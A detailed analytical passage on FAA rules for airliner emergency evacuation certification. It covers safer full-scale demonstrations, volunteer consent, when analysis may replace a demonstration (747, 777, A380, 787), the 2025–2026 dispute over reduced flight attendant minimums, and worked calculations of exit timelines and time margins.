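Three organizations wrote letters of dissent. The Association of Flight Attendants complained that the group had not undertaken "a systematic analysis of the procedures used in conducting full scale evacuation demonstrations". It also feared that without demonstrations the industry would lose information about how crews perform. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that the group had no injury rates for any method between a full demonstration and calculation alone, and said this biased the report toward calculation. According to the FAA's later summary, the dissenters believed that the group could not recommend meaningful ways to prevent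 injuries without first reviewing their causes, and that it had instead concentrated on getting rid of the demonstration.

The dissenters were right about the causes. Two years later the FAA still could not describe most of the injuries, and the group had asked for a data system because no good one existed. The records may have been too poor for the review that the flight attendants wanted. Still, the obvious remedy for a lack of data about slide injuries was to study them, and the group could have put that ahead of any recommendation to do fewer demonstrations.

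The pilots' complaint was harder to answer at the time. The MD-11 ramp test was the kind of middle option they had in mind. Its total of four minor injuries was encouraging, but one program is not enough to establish an injury rate.

Unions and manufacturers agreed on making demonstrations safer, but not on when a manufacturer could use analysis instead. According to the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Emergency Evacuation Subcommittee; Performance Standards Working Group*, a collection of the group's papers, committee members approved the 1993 report by 11 votes to 1. That November they unanimously backed a draft rule to make demonstrations safer. But they split 7 to 7 over new guidance that included how to use analysis in place of a demonstration. They did not agree on a revised version either, and James Likes of Boeing, the assistant chairman, sent it to the FAA in February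 1996.

Congress was meanwhile asking about a stricter test. GAO, the congressional audit agency, considered a 60-second limit in its letter *FAA Evacuation Standards* (1993). It found that airplanes would need more or larger exits and would have to carry fewer passengers. The working group, by contrast, was trying to change the test without changing the airplanes.

### The 2004 changes

The FAA proposed the safer conditions in July 1995 and adopted them in November 2004, thirteen years after the MD-11 tests. The main changes allow but do not require manufacturers to open the doors and inflate the slides before the test, provide a little light outside the airplane, and brief passengers on the safety arrangements for the test.

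The changes are also cheap. The FAA estimated that they would add $1,105 to the cost of a demonstration, which was already $1 million to $2 million. It valued a minor injury at $5,400 and an injury causing paralysis at about $2.06 million, so preventing a single minor injury would more than cover the added cost of a demonstration.

Inflating the slides early prevents anyone from jumping before the slides are ready. It also lets staff place and check the safety mats properly, and makes it less likely that lights or other test equipment will damage a slide as it unfolds.

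Four of the ten commenters opposed this change. Some pointed out that the demonstration would no longer show whether flight attendants could open the doors and get the slides working. The FAA replied that its 1995 proposal already included a requirement that every airline run the partial test, even if its own crew had taken part in the manufacturer's demonstration. Usually only one airline's crew takes part, so the agency expected the rule to increase the number of airlines that had to run the test.

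But the partial test has no passengers. An attendant may have to hold back a crowd while a slide inflates, and inflating the slide early makes this easier or unnecessary. The FAA's method of opening each exit after a delay can restore the lost seconds and perhaps the line of people, but the attendant still doesn't have to judge when the slide is safe.

Another commenter thought that the noise of doors and slides added to the chaos of an evacuation and that a quieter test would be too easy. The FAA said it did not know what effect the noise had, but that people in research trials with slides already inflated had left at rates consistent with those in full-scale demonstrations. It added that manufacturers could play a recording if later evidence showed that the noise mattered.

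One suggestion was to keep the slides packed and change the airplane so that its doors could not open until the slide had inflated. The FAA worried that this would delay escape in a real accident. It also argued that people are less likely to reach a door too early in an accident, because no start signal sets everyone moving at once. If so, the start signal causes part of the danger to volunteers.

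Extra light helps the test director stop a demonstration sooner, but the FAA acknowledged that it would not prevent injuries that occur just as a problem begins. It might not have helped Myles, who was injured in a single trip down a slide, but it could protect the people behind someone who has fallen.

A commenter proposed giving the director night vision goggles so that the hangar could stay dark. The FAA replied that goggles provide no peripheral vision and that the airplane's emergency lights would distort the view. Another commenter cited research from outside aviation in which people evacuated faster in better light. The FAA answered that those people were finding their way along an unfamiliar route, whereas volunteers see the outside light only after getting through the cabin.

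That answer is reasonable for the dim light that the rule allows, especially since the FAA had found no difference in evacuation rates even between daylight and darkness. But if darkness makes so little difference, it probably does not explain why the MD-11 failed in October 1991. The crew's poor coordination or the number of seats is a likelier cause.

Staff may brief passengers on how the test can be stopped and how to leave the building if there is a fire. Manufacturers had already been giving such briefings, without any common standard. Opponents worried that a briefing could help people get out faster, and the FAA agreed that manufacturers would have to word it carefully. A briefing that covers only the test site and the stop signal should barely reduce the test's realism.

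Some commenters saw the proposal as an indirect way of abolishing the full-scale demonstration. The FAA disagreed, because every change concerned how to run a demonstration, and said it would continue to require demonstrations when appropriate.

### Choosing and informing the volunteers

A manufacturer could also reduce injuries by choosing volunteers who are less likely to get hurt. The working group asked for research to identify which ages and sexes were injured least, so that a demonstration could use only those groups. The FAA did not include this in its 1995 proposal because the research had not been done, and any new mix of volunteers would have to evacuate at the same speed as the existing one.

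The mix that the agency adopted in 1993 no longer required anyone over 60 to take part, but it required more volunteers over 50. They had to make up at least 35 percent of passengers, compared with 20 or 25 percent in the two alternative mixes in the FAA's 1989 guidance. In a cabin with 410 seats, that raised the minimum from 82 or 103 people to 144. The new mix would have allowed volunteers aged 60, as Myles was.

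Another idea was to use trained participants who evacuate airplanes regularly. They would probably fall less often, but they would also know where to go, so the test would be a weaker check of whether the lighting and signs can guide a stranger to an exit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, young athletes' times would be unrealistically fast and hard to compare with those from earlier demonstrations.

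Car manufacturers avoid the difficulty by crashing cars with dummies inside, as often as they like. Dummies can show what an impact does to a body, but they can't replace people in an evacuation test because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

In 1995 the working group drafted guidance on obtaining informed consent from volunteers. Volunteers should have time to decide, with no pressure to say yes. They should learn the purpose of the demonstration, its risks, how long it will take, what they will be paid, and what medical treatment and compensation they would get if hurt. Anyone may withdraw without penalty until the demonstration starts, and those who stay give their consent in writing.

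This is fairly compatible with the need for secrecy. The FAA draft withholds the time limit and the share of exits in use from volunteers, but they can understand the risk, including possible broken bones, without knowing these details or which doors will open.

Pressure from an employer is a harder problem, because employees may find it difficult to refuse when a major new product depends on the result, even if nobody pushes them. Most of the MD-11 volunteers worked for McDonnell Douglas, and half of those who turned up for the A380 demonstration worked for Airbus. The draft prohibited coercion and undue influence but still let a company's own employees take part.

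The draft also recommended long sleeves, full-length pants and low-heeled shoes, and gloves for anyone using a slide. Half of the injuries whose type the FAA knew were cuts and abrasions, so these precautions are sensible. But volunteers dressed this way are better protected than many passengers would be. Someone in shorts and sandals might hesitate at the top of a slide, and even a brief hesitation delays everyone waiting to use that exit.

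## When analysis may replace a full-scale demonstration

Under section 25.803(c), the FAA may let a manufacturer skip the full-scale demonstration only if analysis and testing together "will provide data equivalent to" what the demonstration would produce.

The FAA's *Task Force Report on Emergency Evacuation of Transport Airplanes* (1986) explains that an analysis has to show that the airplane would meet the 90-second limit under the conditions of a demonstration, not those of a real emergency. The agency ruled out using accident data for this, partly because investigators can rarely tell how long an evacuation took or how many people used each exit.

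"Equivalent data" could mean several things, but the FAA's 2012 circular defines it fairly narrowly. The analysis has to show, using conservative assumptions, that the airplane can be evacuated in 90 seconds. Much of the disagreement over particular airplanes is about whether that is enough. According to the circular, past demonstrations have produced data on flow rates, slide performance, and passenger and crew behavior. The data on flow rates and slides can be used for a new airplane if its exits are similar. The data on behavior is harder to reuse because behavior depends on the cabin and on what the crew has to do in it.

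### What triggers a new evaluation

A manufacturer has to evaluate every new type of airplane, and also any design change that may affect evacuation. The FAA gives these examples:

- changing the type, number or location of exits
- adding seats beyond the approved maximum
- rearranging seats so that more people would use an exit pair than its rating allows
- classifying an exit as "excess", meaning that the airplane does not need it for its number of seats
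- fitting slides that the FAA has not approved for that model
- adding partitions, galleys or other furnishings that make it harder to reach an exit or for the crew to direct people between exits
- moving the flight attendants' seats

If the manufacturer wants the result to count toward the airline rule as well, it must also evaluate any change to the attendants' duties.

The manufacturer can propose an analysis for any of these, but the FAA decides and can ask for tests of whatever is new.

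| What is new | What the manufacturer may have to test |
|---|---|
| A combination of exit and slide | Flow rate under Appendix J conditions, and exit preparation time |
| Crew training or procedures | Whether attendants can get people out quickly, possibly in a ramp test with a full cabin |
| Passageways or cross-aisles | What happens where people from different aisles merge |
| Emergency lighting | The effect of brighter or dimmer light |
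| Position of attendants' seats | Whether attendants can still manage the evacuation |
| More than one passenger deck | Communication and, if necessary, movement between decks |

If such tests and the analysis together cannot settle the effect of a change, the FAA's guidance calls for a full-scale demonstration.

### From a five percent limit to equivalent data

The first rules allowed analysis to replace a demonstration only for small changes. From 1965, an airline had to run a new demonstration when it introduced a type of airplane, made a major change to the cabin or increased the number of seats by 5 percent or more. A similar 1967 rule let manufacturers change the cabin layout or alter the number of seats by up to 5 percent without repeating a demonstration, as long as an analysis showed that everyone could still get out in time.

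Manufacturers used this provision for small increases and for shortened versions of an airplane, for which they used the longer version's demonstration as evidence. In both cases, they extrapolated only slightly from a demonstration that FAA observers had watched.

In June 1975 the FAA proposed removing the 5 percent limit and accepting either analysis alone or analysis combined with tests. The final rule, *Airworthiness Review Program Amendment No. 7* (1978), took effect that December. It removed the limit but did not allow analysis alone. The agency was concerned that there might not be enough data for a completely new model, or for one with major changes or many more passengers. An evacuation time can still be calculated in such cases, but the flow rates used may come from a different kind of door. To prevent approvals on that basis, the rule required tests and let the FAA reject the data.

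*Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* attributes the 1978 change to injuries among volunteers. The change also left more to the regulator's judgment, because it replaced a 5 percent limit with a requirement that the data be sufficient.

When the FAA removed the airlines' 5 percent limit in 1982, it cited a study of past demonstrations that gave some support for relying on old data. According to the FAA's 1989 circular, the study found that people left through the same type of exit at similar rates on different airplanes, with rare exceptions. Seat spacing, aisle width and cabin layout made no significant difference as long as they met the minimum requirements. If this is right, a manufacturer can measure a flow rate on one airplane and use it for another. But the study had so few demonstrations to compare that it could easily have missed moderate differences.

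### The 747's fifth pair of exits

In 1984 Boeing proposed deactivating one pair of overwing exits on 747s already in service, leaving four pairs of exits on the main deck. The change could make room for more seats, but it would lower the maximum from 550 to 440, so only airplanes with fewer than 440 seats could add any. An FAA regional office approved the proposal based on analysis.

Whether 550 people leave through five exits or 440 leave through four, a demonstration averages 110 people per exit. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* notes that a mathematical analysis would therefore give the same evacuation time for both versions. The calculation ignored the distance between the remaining doors, which had increased to more than 60 feet. No rule limited that distance at the time.

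Flight attendants' unions protested, and a House subcommittee held hearings in June 1985. Critics said that the FAA should have required a full-scale demonstration and had not properly considered how often slides fail. The FAA's administrator, Donald Engen, told the subcommittee that he disapproved of sealing the exits and promised to review his staff's approval. The review found that Boeing had complied with every rule, without any exemption, and was entitled to the approval.

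A demonstration might not have settled the matter either. With 110 people per door, long lines would form, and passengers from the middle of the gap could probably join a line before it cleared. The distance matters more if both doors of a pair are unusable and people have to go on to the next pair, a situation no demonstration tests.

The FAA eventually dealt with the problem in 1989 by adopting a design rule that limited the distance between exits to 60 feet. Boeing complained that the agency applied the rule to the 747 but not to the Lockheed L-1011, which also had exits more than 60 feet apart.

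### Five conditions that called for a demonstration

The dispute also led Engen to set up a task force on evacuation. One of its working groups, with about 40 people from some 30 organizations, agreed that full-scale demonstrations were still sometimes necessary but disagreed about when. Some members wanted them only for unconventional aircraft. Others argued that analysis could never test the whole evacuation system because it left out human factors.

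The FAA decided the question itself. Its 1989 circular called for a full-scale demonstration if any of the following applied:

- There were too few test data for an analysis.
- The arrangement of exits was new, and the number of seats was at or within 5 percent of the maximum that the exits allowed.
- The analysis predicted more people at an exit than any demonstration had shown for that type.
- The crew's duties were harder than in earlier demonstrations, for example because the number of attendants had changed or their seats had moved a long way.
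- The airplane would have over 5 percent more seats than any airplane with the same number and types of exits had demonstrated.

The last condition brought back the 5 percent limit in a looser form, because the earlier airplane could now be a different model.

The corresponding part of the 2012 circular that replaced this one has no such list. In it, the FAA says it will consider analysis for all new and modified airplanes, because fewer demonstrations expose fewer people to injury. The added flexibility lets the agency judge an unusual design on its merits. It also makes the FAA's decisions harder to challenge, because a critic can no longer point to a specific condition the agency ignored.

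### How often manufacturers use each method

The Transportation Department's Inspector General reviewed the manufacturers' reports that the FAA could provide for 1966 to 2017. They covered 43 demonstrations and 29 analyses.

| Period | Demonstrations | Analyses | Analyses as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1969 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 1970s | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 1980s | 13 | 6 | 32% |
| 1990s | 7 | 10 | 59% |
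| 2000s | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| 2010–2017 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

The shift from demonstrations to analysis was uneven. Demonstrations peaked in the 1980s, after the FAA removed the 5 percent limit, and outnumbered analyses again in the 2000s.

These figures probably overstate how many demonstrations analysis has replaced, because some of the analyses may cover changes for which nobody would have run a new demonstration. However, 19 of the 29 supported an increase in seats, the kind of change that most needs checking. The early figures may also be incomplete, because the FAA had to get most of the reports from the manufacturers. They include only one analysis from before 1980, which seems low given that manufacturers were already using analysis for small changes.

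According to *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection*, the FAA had certified six of the ten most common models in the 2017 US fleet by analysis, including the Boeing 737-800 and the Airbus A321. It certified another model by analysis in 2018, based partly on a 1974 demonstration.

### The arguments for and against

Manufacturers' most common argument for analysis is that demonstrations injure volunteers. They say cost matters much less, since a demonstration is cheap compared with developing an airliner. They also argue that analysis gives better evidence, because a demonstration is a single trial, while an analysis can average flow rates from many exits and groups. Staff at Douglas Aircraft considered their calculation more credible than a full-scale demonstration, whose result depends on many human factors.

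Some evidence supports this view. The FAA's task force reported that recent demonstrations had matched the earlier analyses very closely, and that the analyses had been conservative. The Office of Technology Assessment was less sure. It wanted to do a statistical analysis of the numbers behind the manufacturers' models, but Boeing and McDonnell Douglas gave it incomplete data.

The unions' best argument is that a demonstration tests everything at once, including the crew. A calculation depends heavily on passengers dividing sensibly among the exits, and in practice the attendants have to make that happen. Each main door on the A380 handled roughly 100 people a minute, so if 30 people went to the wrong door, the evacuation through it would take about 18 seconds longer. The Office of Technology Assessment found this part of an evacuation hard to analyze mathematically, because the calculations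 do not account for changes in cabin layout or differences in how passengers make decisions.

The flight attendants' 1993 concern about losing information on crew performance has become more serious, because analyses rely on demonstration data and manufacturers ran only two demonstrations between 2010 and 2017.

Averages from many tests probably predict how fast people go through a familiar type of door better than a single trial does. They are less useful for judging whether a crew can manage a new cabin, so the case for analysis is strongest when the attendants' job stays much the same.

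### The 777 and the A380's upper deck

The Boeing 777's maximum passenger capacity rose from 440 to 550 after Boeing added a pair of exits and submitted analyses based on an earlier demonstration. There were still 110 passengers per pair of exits, so if the new doors worked like the old ones, an evacuation should have taken about as long as before.

A 25 percent increase would have been five times the limit in the 1967 rule. Under the 1989 conditions, it would have required a demonstration unless another airplane with the same exits had already passed one with nearly as many seats. The 747, with five pairs of the same type of exit and a 550-seat maximum, was an obvious comparison.

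The average of 110 people per exit assumes that passengers spread out evenly. In a longer cabin with another pair of doors, the crew has more people to direct and more places to send them. The operating rules require more attendants, 11 for 550 seats instead of nine for 440, but the calculation was least useful for predicting whether they could balance the lines.

The A380's upper deck was a simpler case. After the 2006 demonstration, Airbus used analysis to increase the number of seats there. Evacuation through the three upper-deck doors in use had finished 12 to 16 seconds before the limit, at a rate of at least three people per door every two seconds. At that rate, each door could have taken about 20 more people. The airplane, doors and slides were the same ones regulators had seen in use, so Airbus did not have to assume that another model would behave the same way.

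### The 787

The Boeing 787 was a completely new airplane, and in 1978 the FAA had doubted that there would be enough data for an analysis of such an airplane. FlightGlobal reported before the 787's certification that the first versions, the 787-3, 787-8 and 787-9, would not need a full-scale demonstration. Boeing said that the cabin was very similar to those of its 767 and 777, and that it had extensive test data on how passengers moved through them. The FAA confirmed this and said that the 787's exits and passenger numbers resembled those of the two older models, which had gone through several full-scale demonstrations. It would rely on those tests and a new analysis. Boeing had not yet discussed the longer 787-10 with the agency.

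The FAA treated the 787 as new in structure but similar to earlier aircraft for evacuation. That is reasonable for the flow of passengers through the doors, which does not depend on the fuselage material. The A380 had no such close precedent, and regulators had insisted on a demonstration for it.

The 787's history became a political issue in May 2026, when two Democratic senators, Duckworth and Baldwin (2026), wrote to FAA administrator Bryan Bedford that the airplane "never underwent full, in-person evacuation testing". The FAA told CBS News that a full evacuation had taken place when the 787 was certified, according to *Senators Duckworth and Baldwin Scrutinize FAA Minimum Crew Standards* (2026), published by APFA, the union for American Airlines' flight attendants. The union disputes the FAA's claim. The FAA's earlier statement was more specific and agrees with Boeing's, so the senators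 are almost certainly right about the 787-8 and 787-9.

### Fewer flight attendants than doors

The senators were writing mainly about crew numbers. In June 2025 the FAA approved a minimum of seven flight attendants for American's 787-9P, a version of the 787-9 with a larger premium cabin. The airplane has eight exit doors. United had received the same minimum for its 787s in 2020, and Delta a minimum of six for its Airbus A330-200s and A330-300s in 2017. These minimums leave up to two doors without an attendant. In APFA's *Safety First* (2025), the union's president, Julie Hedrick, told Bedford that every exit door on a widebody had had an attendant from the 1970s until the COVID-19 pandemic.

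The operating rules require one attendant for every 50 seats, regardless of the number of doors. An airplane with eight doors and 440 seats needs nine attendants, enough for one at each door. With 350 seats or fewer, it needs at most seven, which is too few to cover every door. The shortage therefore arises in more spacious cabins, which also have fewer people to evacuate.

According to APFA, a flight attendants' union, the FAA based its approval on the original 787 analysis and a partial exercise. Seven attendants used four doors, and 11 people sat in the cabin as passenger "observers", but none of them went down a slide. The union called the exercise "nothing more than a checked box".

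The exercise closely resembles the 15-second partial test, which an airline must also run when it changes the number of attendants. The FAA originally proposed choosing the attendants for that test at random and prohibiting coaching just before it. The union is right that such a test provides little evidence of how a full cabin would empty. The FAA's only evidence on that was the original analysis, which relied on demonstrations of other airplanes.

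American says it does not intend to schedule flights with seven attendants. View from the Wing's *‘Unsafe And Unacceptable’* reports that the airline told the union it wanted the lower minimum only as a fallback. If an attendant became ill or injured during a layover, the flight could leave with seven instead of being canceled, according to One Mile at a Time's *American Flight Attendant Union Makes Absurd 787 Staffing Argument*. Flights with seven attendants would therefore be rare, but that does not show whether seven are enough.

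The FAA told CBS News that it would reply to the senators directly. It had already defended existing crew numbers in 2022. In *Aircraft Cabin Evacuation Standards* (2022), the FAA told Congress that an advisory committee had reviewed nearly 300 real evacuations over a decade and found a very high level of safety, but had also made 27 recommendations. Aviation A2Z's *Flight Attendants Union Wants More Crew on Widebody Jets* (2026) reports that the FAA concluded current staffing was not inadequate.

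That record is weak evidence about the new minimums. Delta's approval came in 2017 and United's in 2020, so many of the evacuations predate them. Airlines also often fly with more attendants than required, and good results with a larger crew do not show that a smaller one would do as well. Aviation A2Z reports that American usually flies with extra attendants, and View from the Wing reports the same of Delta's A330s.

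Unions worry about unattended doors. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, says in NTD's *Flight Attendants Union Joins Congressional FAA Inquiry* that people in past accidents opened unsafe exits, which caused injuries and let in smoke. Duckworth and Baldwin add that one attendant may have to handle two doors up to 19 feet apart and could be hurt in the crash. They asked the FAA to study how an attendant would start evacuating people through one door, cross a crowded galley or aisle, and then open the other.

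A smaller test could measure the delay more directly than a full-scale demonstration. The FAA's 2012 guidance already provides for tests of whether attendants can manage an evacuation from new positions. For the 787, this could be a ramp test of one full section of the cabin, with a single attendant responsible for both doors.

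## Calculating an evacuation time from test data

In 1982 Boeing presented the FAA with a way to calculate evacuation times from a timeline of events at each exit. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, every segment of the timeline came from tests that the FAA had witnessed or that could be verified on film or video. Douglas Aircraft adopted a similar method, using "industry-accepted averages" for some of the figures.

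The FAA's 1989 circular listed what a manufacturer should consider at each exit but gave no formula. The advisory working group that was set up before the MD-11 tests included a formula in its 1995 draft guidance, and the FAA kept it in the 2012 circular, which remains in force.

### The timeline at one exit

The method treats each exit separately. For an exit that *n* people use:

Total time = exit preparation time + (*n* − 1) × average interval between people

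Exit preparation time runs from the start signal until the first person reaches the ground. It has five parts:

- An attendant, or a passenger at some overwing exits, reacts to the signal.
- That person opens the exit.
- The slide inflates until it is rigid enough to carry someone safely, even if its end is not yet touching the ground.
- The first person hesitates before getting onto the slide.
- The first person slides down.

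In the A380 demonstration, according to timings Rosenkrans took from video, the front main-deck door began to move five seconds after the lights went out, and the first person was on the slide eight seconds after that. *Report on the Testing and Systematic Evaluation of the airEXODUS Aircraft Evacuation* (Galea, Blake and Lawrence, 2005) gives a typical range of one to two seconds for the descent, based on certification data.

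A manufacturer can time the whole evacuation sequence or measure its parts separately and add them up. Adding is useful when only one part has changed. For example, if a new slide takes a second longer to inflate, the manufacturer can substitute the new inflation time and keep the other measurements. At some overwing exits, a person can be out on the wing before the slide is ready, so the manufacturer may have to base the calculation on when the first person reaches the ground.

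The formula uses *n* − 1 because exit preparation time already includes the first person. If 90 people leave through a door, there are 89 intervals between the first and the last. The formula also adds the time on the slide only once, because people slide down while others are still coming through the door.

To find the average interval between people, an analyst picks a fixed line in the video of an earlier test and notes when the first and last people cross it. If the 61st and last person crosses 60 seconds after the first, the average interval is one second and the flow rate is 60 people per minute.

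Under the circular, a manufacturer with several tests averages the intervals between people instead of the flow rates, which gives a slightly more cautious answer. Suppose 60 people a minute went through a door in one test and 90 in another. The average rate is 75 a minute, or one person every 0.80 seconds. The two intervals are 1.00 and 0.67 seconds, which average 0.83. For 90 people, averaging the intervals adds about three seconds to the calculated time.

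### Where the numbers may come from

Successful full-scale demonstrations are the preferred source of data. A manufacturer can also use a failed one, but it must check that the failure did not distort the figures and that the new airplane does not have the same fault. For each figure from a demonstration, it must record the airplane model, the date, the regulation that applied and the exit. It must also list the times of the events themselves, so that a reviewer can check them against the video.

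The manufacturer should adjust figures affected by an unusual event, such as someone jumping before the slide was ready, and document the adjustment. If it leaves out a relevant certification test that officials witnessed, it must explain why, and the FAA must agree. The FAA's copy of the 1995 draft does not require the agency's agreement, so the agency tightened this part. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could improve its average by dropping its slowest tests, as long as it gave a reason.

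Component tests can supply missing data. A slide's inflation time does not depend on the people using it or on the lighting, so a manufacturer can take that figure from a test of the slide alone. The rate at which people use the slide depends on both, but the tests for a slide's separate FAA approval involve people and resemble Appendix J conditions closely enough for the manufacturer to use the results, provided they match how the slide would perform on the airplane in question.

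A manufacturer can also compare a new slide or exit with a familiar one by having groups of volunteers use both in different orders. People get faster with practice, so if everyone used the new slide last, it would look better than it is. Varying the order spreads the effect of practice across both.

*Aircraft Evacuations onto Escape Slides and Platforms II* (McLean, George and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment of this kind run for the FAA. The researchers had 174 volunteers aged 18 to 40 evacuate a mock Boeing 737 cabin in five groups. Each group used a slide at one door and a level platform at the opposite door, through openings 48, 60 and 72 inches high, with the trials in a different order for each group. The researchers had planned a sixth group but stopped early after several injuries.

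People left much faster onto the platform than onto the slide. Lowering the opening to 48 inches slowed people using the slide, because they had to bend and then jump, but made no significant difference with the platform. A manufacturer that compared two door heights using platforms could therefore have concluded that height did not matter. McLean and colleagues warned against casually applying results from one means of descent to another, and said that even two types of slide might not be interchangeable.

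The 2012 circular addresses part of this problem by advising that a comparison may have to take place under Appendix J conditions unless other tests have confirmed how people use the new equipment. For example, people might hesitate in the dark at a dimly lit slide that they jumped onto readily in daylight.

The FAA's 1989 circular was stricter about data than the 2012 circular. It excluded flow rates from slide approval tests and from comparison trials that did not meet all the conditions of a demonstration. It also called for at least five measured exits of the same type if the data came from a different model, and normally three if they came from the same model. The 2012 circular sets no minimum number but adds a numerical safety margin for the result. That margin is less reliable when the averages behind it come from only one or two exits, because such averages could easily be too fast.

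### How similar the airplanes must be

Under the circular, a manufacturer can use a flow rate from one airplane for another only if it makes a strong case for similarity. For example, the dimensions of a new door system should match those of the one already tested. The manufacturer must describe the new cabin's aisles, cross-aisles, passageways and exits in detail, along with anything that blocks the crew's view. If it has changed part of an earlier installation in a way that affects performance, it should provide data for both versions.

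The practice of borrowing flow rates rests largely on *An FAA Analysis of Aircraft Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (Barthelmess, 1982), the study of past demonstrations that the FAA relied on in 1982. Barthelmess found similar rates for the same type of exit on different aircraft models, and observed that passengers tend to form continuous lines at the available exits. The formula works because, while there is a line, the flow rate depends on the exit and little on how passengers reached it.

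In videos of 22 certification demonstrations, Galea and colleagues found that large Type A doors in the middle of the cabin generally had higher flow rates than those at the ends. People can reach a mid-cabin door from three directions, along the aisle from the front and the rear and through the cross-aisle, so the space in front of it fills up more. A manufacturer that used a mid-cabin rate for a door at the end would therefore calculate an evacuation time that was too short.

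The Air Line Pilots Association objected to the 1995 draft partly because it thought manufacturers could use data from "only vaguely related aircraft". Flight attendants complained that terms such as "similar cabin configuration" were undefined. The working group conceded that some of the wording was open to interpretation, but replied that other paragraphs set specific requirements and that the FAA would judge each case. A definition that covered every cabin would be hard to write. But the result can depend as much on how the FAA judges similarity as on the arithmetic, and someone checking the analysis cannot verify that judgment from a video.

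### Deciding how many people use each exit

The formula needs a number of people for each exit. The manufacturer chooses these numbers and marks them on a plan of the cabin, with lines showing which seats are assigned to which exit. The plan has to reflect where people sit and how many people have evacuated through similar exits. It also represents what the flight attendants will try to achieve.

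Sending equal numbers of people to each door is rarely the fastest plan. In the A380 demonstration, 551 people left the main deck through five doors, an average of about 110 per door. If 110 people had used each door, at the rates in Rosenkrans's timings, evacuation would have finished after about 63 seconds at the fourth door and about 86 seconds at the fifth. In fact, more people used the fourth door and fewer used the fifth, and evacuation through both finished within 77 seconds. The fifth door may have been slow partly because fewer people were waiting for it, so the 86-second figure is only a rough estimate, but it shows how much time a crew can save by sending people to the faster door.

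To get such a balance, attendants may have to direct passengers past a usable exit to one with a shorter line. Galea and colleagues studied a demonstration with 440 passengers in which about a third of those who left through the front door had been redirected from the middle of the cabin.

A manufacturer may include this in its analysis only if a crew has done it in a full-scale demonstration, at the same type of exit and on an airplane with the same number of aisles. The 1995 draft required only that a crew had done it in some demonstration. The manufacturer also needs test data showing that attendants can reach their assigned exits. It should not plan for an attendant to walk past one exit to reach another, unless the exit being passed is right beside the attendant's seat. If the two exits of a pair perform differently, the analysis has to use the worse one.

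These rules prevent a manufacturer from choosing whichever numbers give the shortest evacuation time, but they cannot guarantee that a crew in a new cabin will match the numbers used in the calculation.

### An example with three doors

As an example of how to present data, the circular gives figures for three left-side doors from the Boeing 757-200's certification demonstration. It does not assign people to the doors, so the numbers of people below are illustrative. They add up to 240, including crew.

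| Door | Exit preparation time (s) | Average interval (s) | People | Total time (s) | Seconds left before 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1L (front) | 8.1 | 0.847 | 90 | 83.5 | 6.5 |
| 2L | 11.8 | 0.873 | 85 | 85.1 | 4.9 |
| 4L (rear) | 10.0 | 1.154 | 65 | 83.9 | 6.1 |

For door 1L, 89 intervals of 0.847 seconds take 75.4 seconds, and exit preparation adds 8.1 seconds. The rear door gets fewer people because it handles only 52 a minute, compared with about 70 at each of the others. All three doors finish within two seconds of one another.

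Evacuation through each door must finish in less than 90 seconds, and all the predicted times here meet that limit. But these times come from averages, so a door with a predicted time of 89.9 seconds would take longer than that in roughly half of all demonstrations. The FAA therefore also wants evidence that the analysis is conservative. One form of evidence is the time margin, the sum of the seconds left at each exit, which should be at least nine seconds and is 17.5 here.

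Nine seconds is 10 percent of the 90-second limit, and the FAA based it on what existing airliners had achieved. It is the total time to spare across all the exits, not a requirement to finish in 81 seconds. With three exits, each needs an average of three seconds to spare, while with eight, as on the A380, each needs little more than one. The reserve at each exit therefore shrinks as the number of exits grows, although a larger cabin also gives a crew more opportunities to send people to the wrong door.

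### What the sum can hide

If five people leave through the rear door instead of the front one, the front door finishes at 79.2 seconds and the rear door at 89.6. One more person at the rear door would take it past the limit, but the time margin has fallen only from 17.5 to 16 seconds.

| People at 1L / 2L / 4L | Total times (s) | Time margin (s) | Meets both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 85 / 65 | 83.5 / 85.1 / 83.9 | 17.5 | Yes |
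| 85 / 85 / 70 | 79.2 / 85.1 / 89.6 | 16.0 | Yes |
| 84 / 85 / 71 | 78.4 / 85.1 / 90.8 | 15.7 | No, 4L is too slow |
| 97 / 90 / 63 | 89.4 / 89.5 / 81.5 | 9.5 | Yes |

The total margin barely changes because most of the time lost at one door is gained at the other. Each person who moves from the front door to the rear adds 1.154 seconds at the rear and saves 0.847 seconds at the front, which reduces the total margin by about 0.3 seconds. If the two doors had the same flow rate, the total margin would not change, however long one line became.

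A measure of balance might not reveal the problem either. Galea and colleagues use a statistic that is zero when all exits finish together and rises as their finishing times spread out. They consider a demonstration well balanced at 0.1 or below. The second allocation in the table would meet that standard, although the rear door is less than half a second from failing.

With these three doors, 257 people could get out within 90 seconds if the crew divided them perfectly. Requiring a nine-second margin lowers the maximum to 250. But to reach 250, the manufacturer has to fill the two faster doors almost to the limit and leave most of the spare time at the rear door. The last allocation in the table does this, and one extra person at either of the faster doors would cause a failure. The margin rule therefore doesn't ensure that every door has time to spare.

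One argument for adding up the spare seconds at all the doors is that attendants can send people from a line that is too long to a door that has time left. This works well for neighboring doors. In the second allocation, however, most of the spare time is at the front of the airplane, and the people who need it are in line at the back. They would have to notice the problem early and then walk most of the length of the cabin.

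The FAA acknowledges in its 2012 circular that this way of showing conservatism depends on the crew's ability to balance the number of people among the exits. The 1995 draft had the same formula without that warning. Requiring a minimum margin at each exit would be a simple remedy. Even three seconds per door, which adds up to the same nine seconds for this airplane, would have ruled out the second and fourth allocations.

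### Using slower rates instead

The circular also lets a manufacturer show that its calculation is conservative without using the time margin. The manufacturer can repeat the calculation with a slower flow and a longer exit preparation time than average, for example by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the test results vary). Evacuation through every door must still finish within 90 seconds.

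Suppose that one standard deviation is 5 percent for the intervals and one second for exit preparation. With the original allocation, the three doors would take 88.3, 89.8 and 88.5 seconds, so the airplane would pass. With five people moved to the rear door, it would take 94.6 seconds, and the airplane would fail. Unlike the time margin, this approach detects the uneven allocation because it tests each door separately, so a faster door can't offset a slower one.

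Less consistent data also require a larger safety allowance. A door that let through between 68 and 72 people a minute in ten tests needs a smaller allowance than one that let through between 55 and 85.

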